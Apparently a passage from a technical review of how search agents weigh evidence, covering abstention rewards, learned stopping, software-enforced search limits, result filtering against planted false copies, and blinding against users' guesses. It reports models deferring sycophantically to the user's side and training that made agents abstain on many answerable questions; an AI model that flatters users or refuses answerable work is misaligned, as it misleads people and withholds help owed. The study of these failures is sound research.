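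Yang and colleagues then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with a new reward. The agent earns 1 for a right answer if it has retrieved the decisive passage and 0.25 if it has not. It loses λ, set to 0.10, for a wrong answer. It earns 1 for abstaining if the passage is missing and 0 if the passage is available.

If a right answer earns *g* instead of 1, the threshold for answering changes from λ/(1 + λ) to λ/(g + λ). The threshold is about 9 percent with the passage, where *g* is 1, and about 29 percent without it, where *g* is 0.25. If an agent thinks its answer has a 0.2 probability of being right, answering with the passage is worth 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12, so it should answer. Without the passage, answering is worth 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, so it should search again or abstain.

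These thresholds assume that abstaining earns nothing, but an agent that hasn't found the passage can't be sure the passage exists. If the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance the passage is missing, abstaining earns 0.1 on average, and the threshold for answering without the passage rises from 29 to 57 percent. For a question about a drug dose, a developer might set λ to 9, so that an agent with the passage answers only when it is at least 90 percent sure.

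The usual training arithmetic would cancel out the size of this penalty. Suppose one of five runs abstains and scores 0, and the other four answer wrongly and score −λ. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention +2 and each wrong answer −0.5, whatever λ is. Yang and colleagues skip the division, so with λ at 0.10 the adjusted scores are +0.08 and −0.02. When they kept the division, the model soon abstained on 61 to 79 percent of questions it could have answered.

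They also give the agent a bonus for retrieving the decisive passage and the articles that lead to it. The bonus depends only on what the agent has retrieved, so it encourages searching without favouring either answering or abstaining afterwards.

With eight false copies in the collection, untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer to 58.8 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer, while the version trained with EchoSpec did so for 28.9 percent. The trained agent reached the decisive passage in 25.8 percent of runs, compared with 7.1 percent for the untrained one. Its accuracy tripled, but only to 16.7 percent. Both parts of the training mattered, because the false-answer rate was 47.2 percent with demonstrations alone and 69.4 percent with reinforcement learning alone. The trained agent also followed false copies twice as often when they came from a model that had not written the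 training copies (38.8 percent, compared with 19.0 percent).

EchoSpec made the agent abstain more often, but not much better at abstaining only when it lacked evidence. It abstained on 37.6 percent of questions whose decisive passage was missing, but also on 27.8 percent of those whose passage was available. Because it had learned to discount repeated claims, it also benefited less from copies of a true one. With eight copies, it answered 44 and 43 percent of questions correctly on the two test sets, compared with 63 and 51 percent for Search-R1.

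### Teaching an agent when it has enough

Liu and colleagues directly trained an agent to decide when to stop gathering information. Their method, CaRT, uses pairs of nearly identical histories, one in which the agent should stop and one in which it should continue. In the medical version, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and a separate model attempts a diagnosis after each reply. They find a reply that raises the diagnosis success rate by at least 50 percent and label the history up to that point "terminate". They then swap the last question and reply for an exchange that leaves the rate below 30 percent, and label the result "continue". GPT-4o writes a reason for each label, and the agent learns to produce both the reason and the decision.

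Training on pairs keeps the model from using the length of the conversation to decide when to stop. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. In the three conversations that Liu and colleagues plotted, a model trained on pairs became much more likely to stop when the decisive reply arrived. CaRT also led to more correct diagnoses than always asking a fixed number of questions equal to CaRT's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions absent from its training data.

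The written reasons improved stopping decisions in full conversations but lowered accuracy on a test of 102 histories. The model trained on pairs alone chose correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the model that also wrote reasons and 57 percent for the untrained model.

Liu and colleagues tested CaRT on diagnosis and mathematics, not on document search. A search version could pair two histories, one ending with the arts committee's minutes and the other with a second copy of the newspaper preview. The decisive document would have to support the agent's first answer in some pairs and contradict it in others. Otherwise the agent might learn to stop when a document agrees with its answer, or when one disagrees, instead of when it has good evidence. CaRT also left the choice of questions to another model, so it would not fix one-sided queries.

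### Rules that software enforces

A model may not follow a stopping rule stated in its prompt. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* compared a stated rule with an enforced one. Both required the agent to stop searching and answer after five consecutive results it judged useless. In the enforced version, the surrounding software counted the verdicts the agent gave in copies of the conversation. After five "useless" verdicts in a row, the software removed the search tools, so the agent could only answer.

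The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over six conditions in which the search tool worked, failed throughout, or failed for part of the run. The last column is for a prompt that included the budget and a note that a missing answer counted as wrong, but no stopping rule.

| Model | No rule | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Budget stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
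| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 52.6 | 57.2 | 58.1 |

Enforcing the rule helped every model, but just stating it had little effect. For Claude Haiku 4.5, stating the rule added 4.3 points and enforcing it added another 5.0. Showing the smaller models their running count did not make them use it to decide when to stop.

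Stating the budget worked about as well as enforcement for most models and better for Qwen2.5-7B, so an operator should try that simpler change too. One advantage of enforcement is that the agent stops at the same point even when the budget doubles. But enforcement can also stop the agent too soon. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, enforcement lowered success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B.

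This rule ends fruitless searches, so it won't make an agent look for contrary evidence. To do that, the software would have to refuse an answer until the agent had run a search that could prove the answer wrong. In the nearest test, Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 run at least three searches, which helped much more against one false copy than against eight. An agent can meet a minimum with queries that don't test its answer. Software could instead check the queries' content, for example by requiring one that leaves out the name the agent favours, but neither experiment tried this.

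Software can also filter results before the agent reads them. Yang and colleagues tested a filter called TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and discards suspicious groups. When the results included eight false copies, it cut untrained Qwen2.5-7B's rate of false answers from 58.8 to 22.8 percent, below EchoSpec's rate. But accuracy reached only 9.4 percent, because removing false pages doesn't retrieve the true one. When the copies were true, the filter roughly halved accuracy, from 52 to 25 percent on one test set and from 43 to 21 percent on the other.

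### Hiding the favoured answer

An agent that searches without seeing the user's guess can't put that guess in a query or defer to it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of blinding on judgments that did not involve search. They gave two models both parties' accounts of 60 disputes and asked which side was right, changing only which account the user claimed as their own.

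For GPT-4.1, a party's log-odds of winning were 9.34 higher on average when that party was the user, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. Telling the model to ignore who the user was reduced this bias but did not remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 against the user.

Christian and Mazor then gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, replacing "my side" and "their side" with random letters, and showed the copy's verdict to the original model. This reduced the bias far more than any instruction. Some of the bias returned when the original model responded to the verdict, because GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 83 percent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 percent when it did not.

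It is safer for the surrounding software to remove information that could bias a decision than to rely on the model to do so, because the models were poor at blinding themselves. Without help, they rarely consulted a copy of themselves about disputes. In a related test on decisions about people of different races and genders, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18 to 33 percent of the requests that were meant to be neutral.

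Christian and Mazor did not test search agents, but Xiao and Yu's runs without a guess show roughly how a search agent would behave if its guess were hidden. Hiding a wrong guess would have raised Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, and hiding a right one would have lowered it by 30.5. Hiding every guess would improve Luna's overall accuracy only if fewer than about 59 percent of its guesses were right. Software could reduce the loss from hiding right guesses by restoring the guess after the search, when the agent can check it against the documents, but Xiao and Yu did not test this.

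Blinding also leaves the agent's memory in place. Zhang and Li addressed this by replacing gene names with codes, which made agents far more likely to follow altered data. An agent searching the open web needs the real names, so software could hide them only while the agent weighs documents it has already collected.

### What correction can cost

Extra checking takes time and money. With visible reasoning, Dual-Goal doubled the amount of text that Qwen3-8B wrote per turn. Another search is worthwhile only if its result could change the answer, so an agent with good reason to be nearly certain of a fact should not have to search for evidence against it.

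Asking an agent for both sides can also produce false balance. In one of Xiao and Yu's runs on result order, Haiku 4.5 opened one document naming Maren Morrow as a symposium's director and one naming Ines Ashdown. It reported that the sources conflicted and chose neither, although more documents in the collection named Ashdown. It had no tool calls left to look for a tiebreaker.

Counting documents would not have been enough in the experiment with user guesses, because each author had three in support. Those for the right author were firsthand records from the time, while those for the wrong author were later attributions. Agents told to read both sides should therefore have enough budget to settle a disagreement, and should also be told to check what each source's claims are based on.

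The most serious risk is that an agent with the right answer will abandon it after finding a misleading source. Xiao and Yu tested their instructions only after wrong guesses, so the size of this loss is unknown. Suppose users' guesses are right 70 percent of the time. Searching for evidence against the leading answer raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points when the guess was wrong, which averages 0.3 × 23 = 6.9 points over all questions. The instruction would lower overall accuracy if it reduced accuracy by more than about 10 points when the guess was right.

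### A procedure for one research run

Suppose the user again asks who directed the Orrin Bay Music Festival in 2011, and adds that it was probably Daniel Verrill.

1. **Set the guess aside.** Software removes Verrill's name from the request and stores it. The agent receives only the neutral question, its budget and a warning that the run must end with an answer or an abstention. Xiao and Yu's runs without a guess support this step when the guess is wrong.

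2. **Search neutrally, then search against the leading answer.** If the agent comes to favour Verrill, it looks for records that could rule him out, such as a change of director. This instruction helped four of the six models tested. An operator should leave it out for a model that responds as MiniMax did.

3. **Count copies once.** The travel page copied the newspaper preview, so software groups the two as one source. It keeps one page from each group, because discarding whole groups can remove true evidence. *Untested in this form.*

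4. **Check the search before accepting an answer.** Software confirms that at least one query could have returned evidence for another name, and that the agent opened the strongest contrary document it found. If not, the search continues while budget remains. *Untested.*

5. **End a search that has failed.** After five consecutive results that the agent judges useless, software removes the search tools. This worked on small, fixed collections, but the right number for the open web is unknown.

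6. **Let a fresh copy weigh the evidence.** Software gives a new copy of the model the preview, the notice and the minutes, with their dates and origins but without the first agent's conclusion. Supplying decisive passages directly has helped agents that failed to open them. *Untested as a way to judge a search agent's evidence.*

7. **Restore the guess and decide.** The copy now learns that the user suggested Verrill, and considers whether the user might know something the documents omit. It answers if its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the harm of a mistake, and otherwise abstains. Its reply names the best evidence on each side. *Untested.*

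An operator should test the whole procedure on questions with known answers, including right guesses from the user as often as they occur in real use. The operator should then remove any step that loses more correct answers than it gains.
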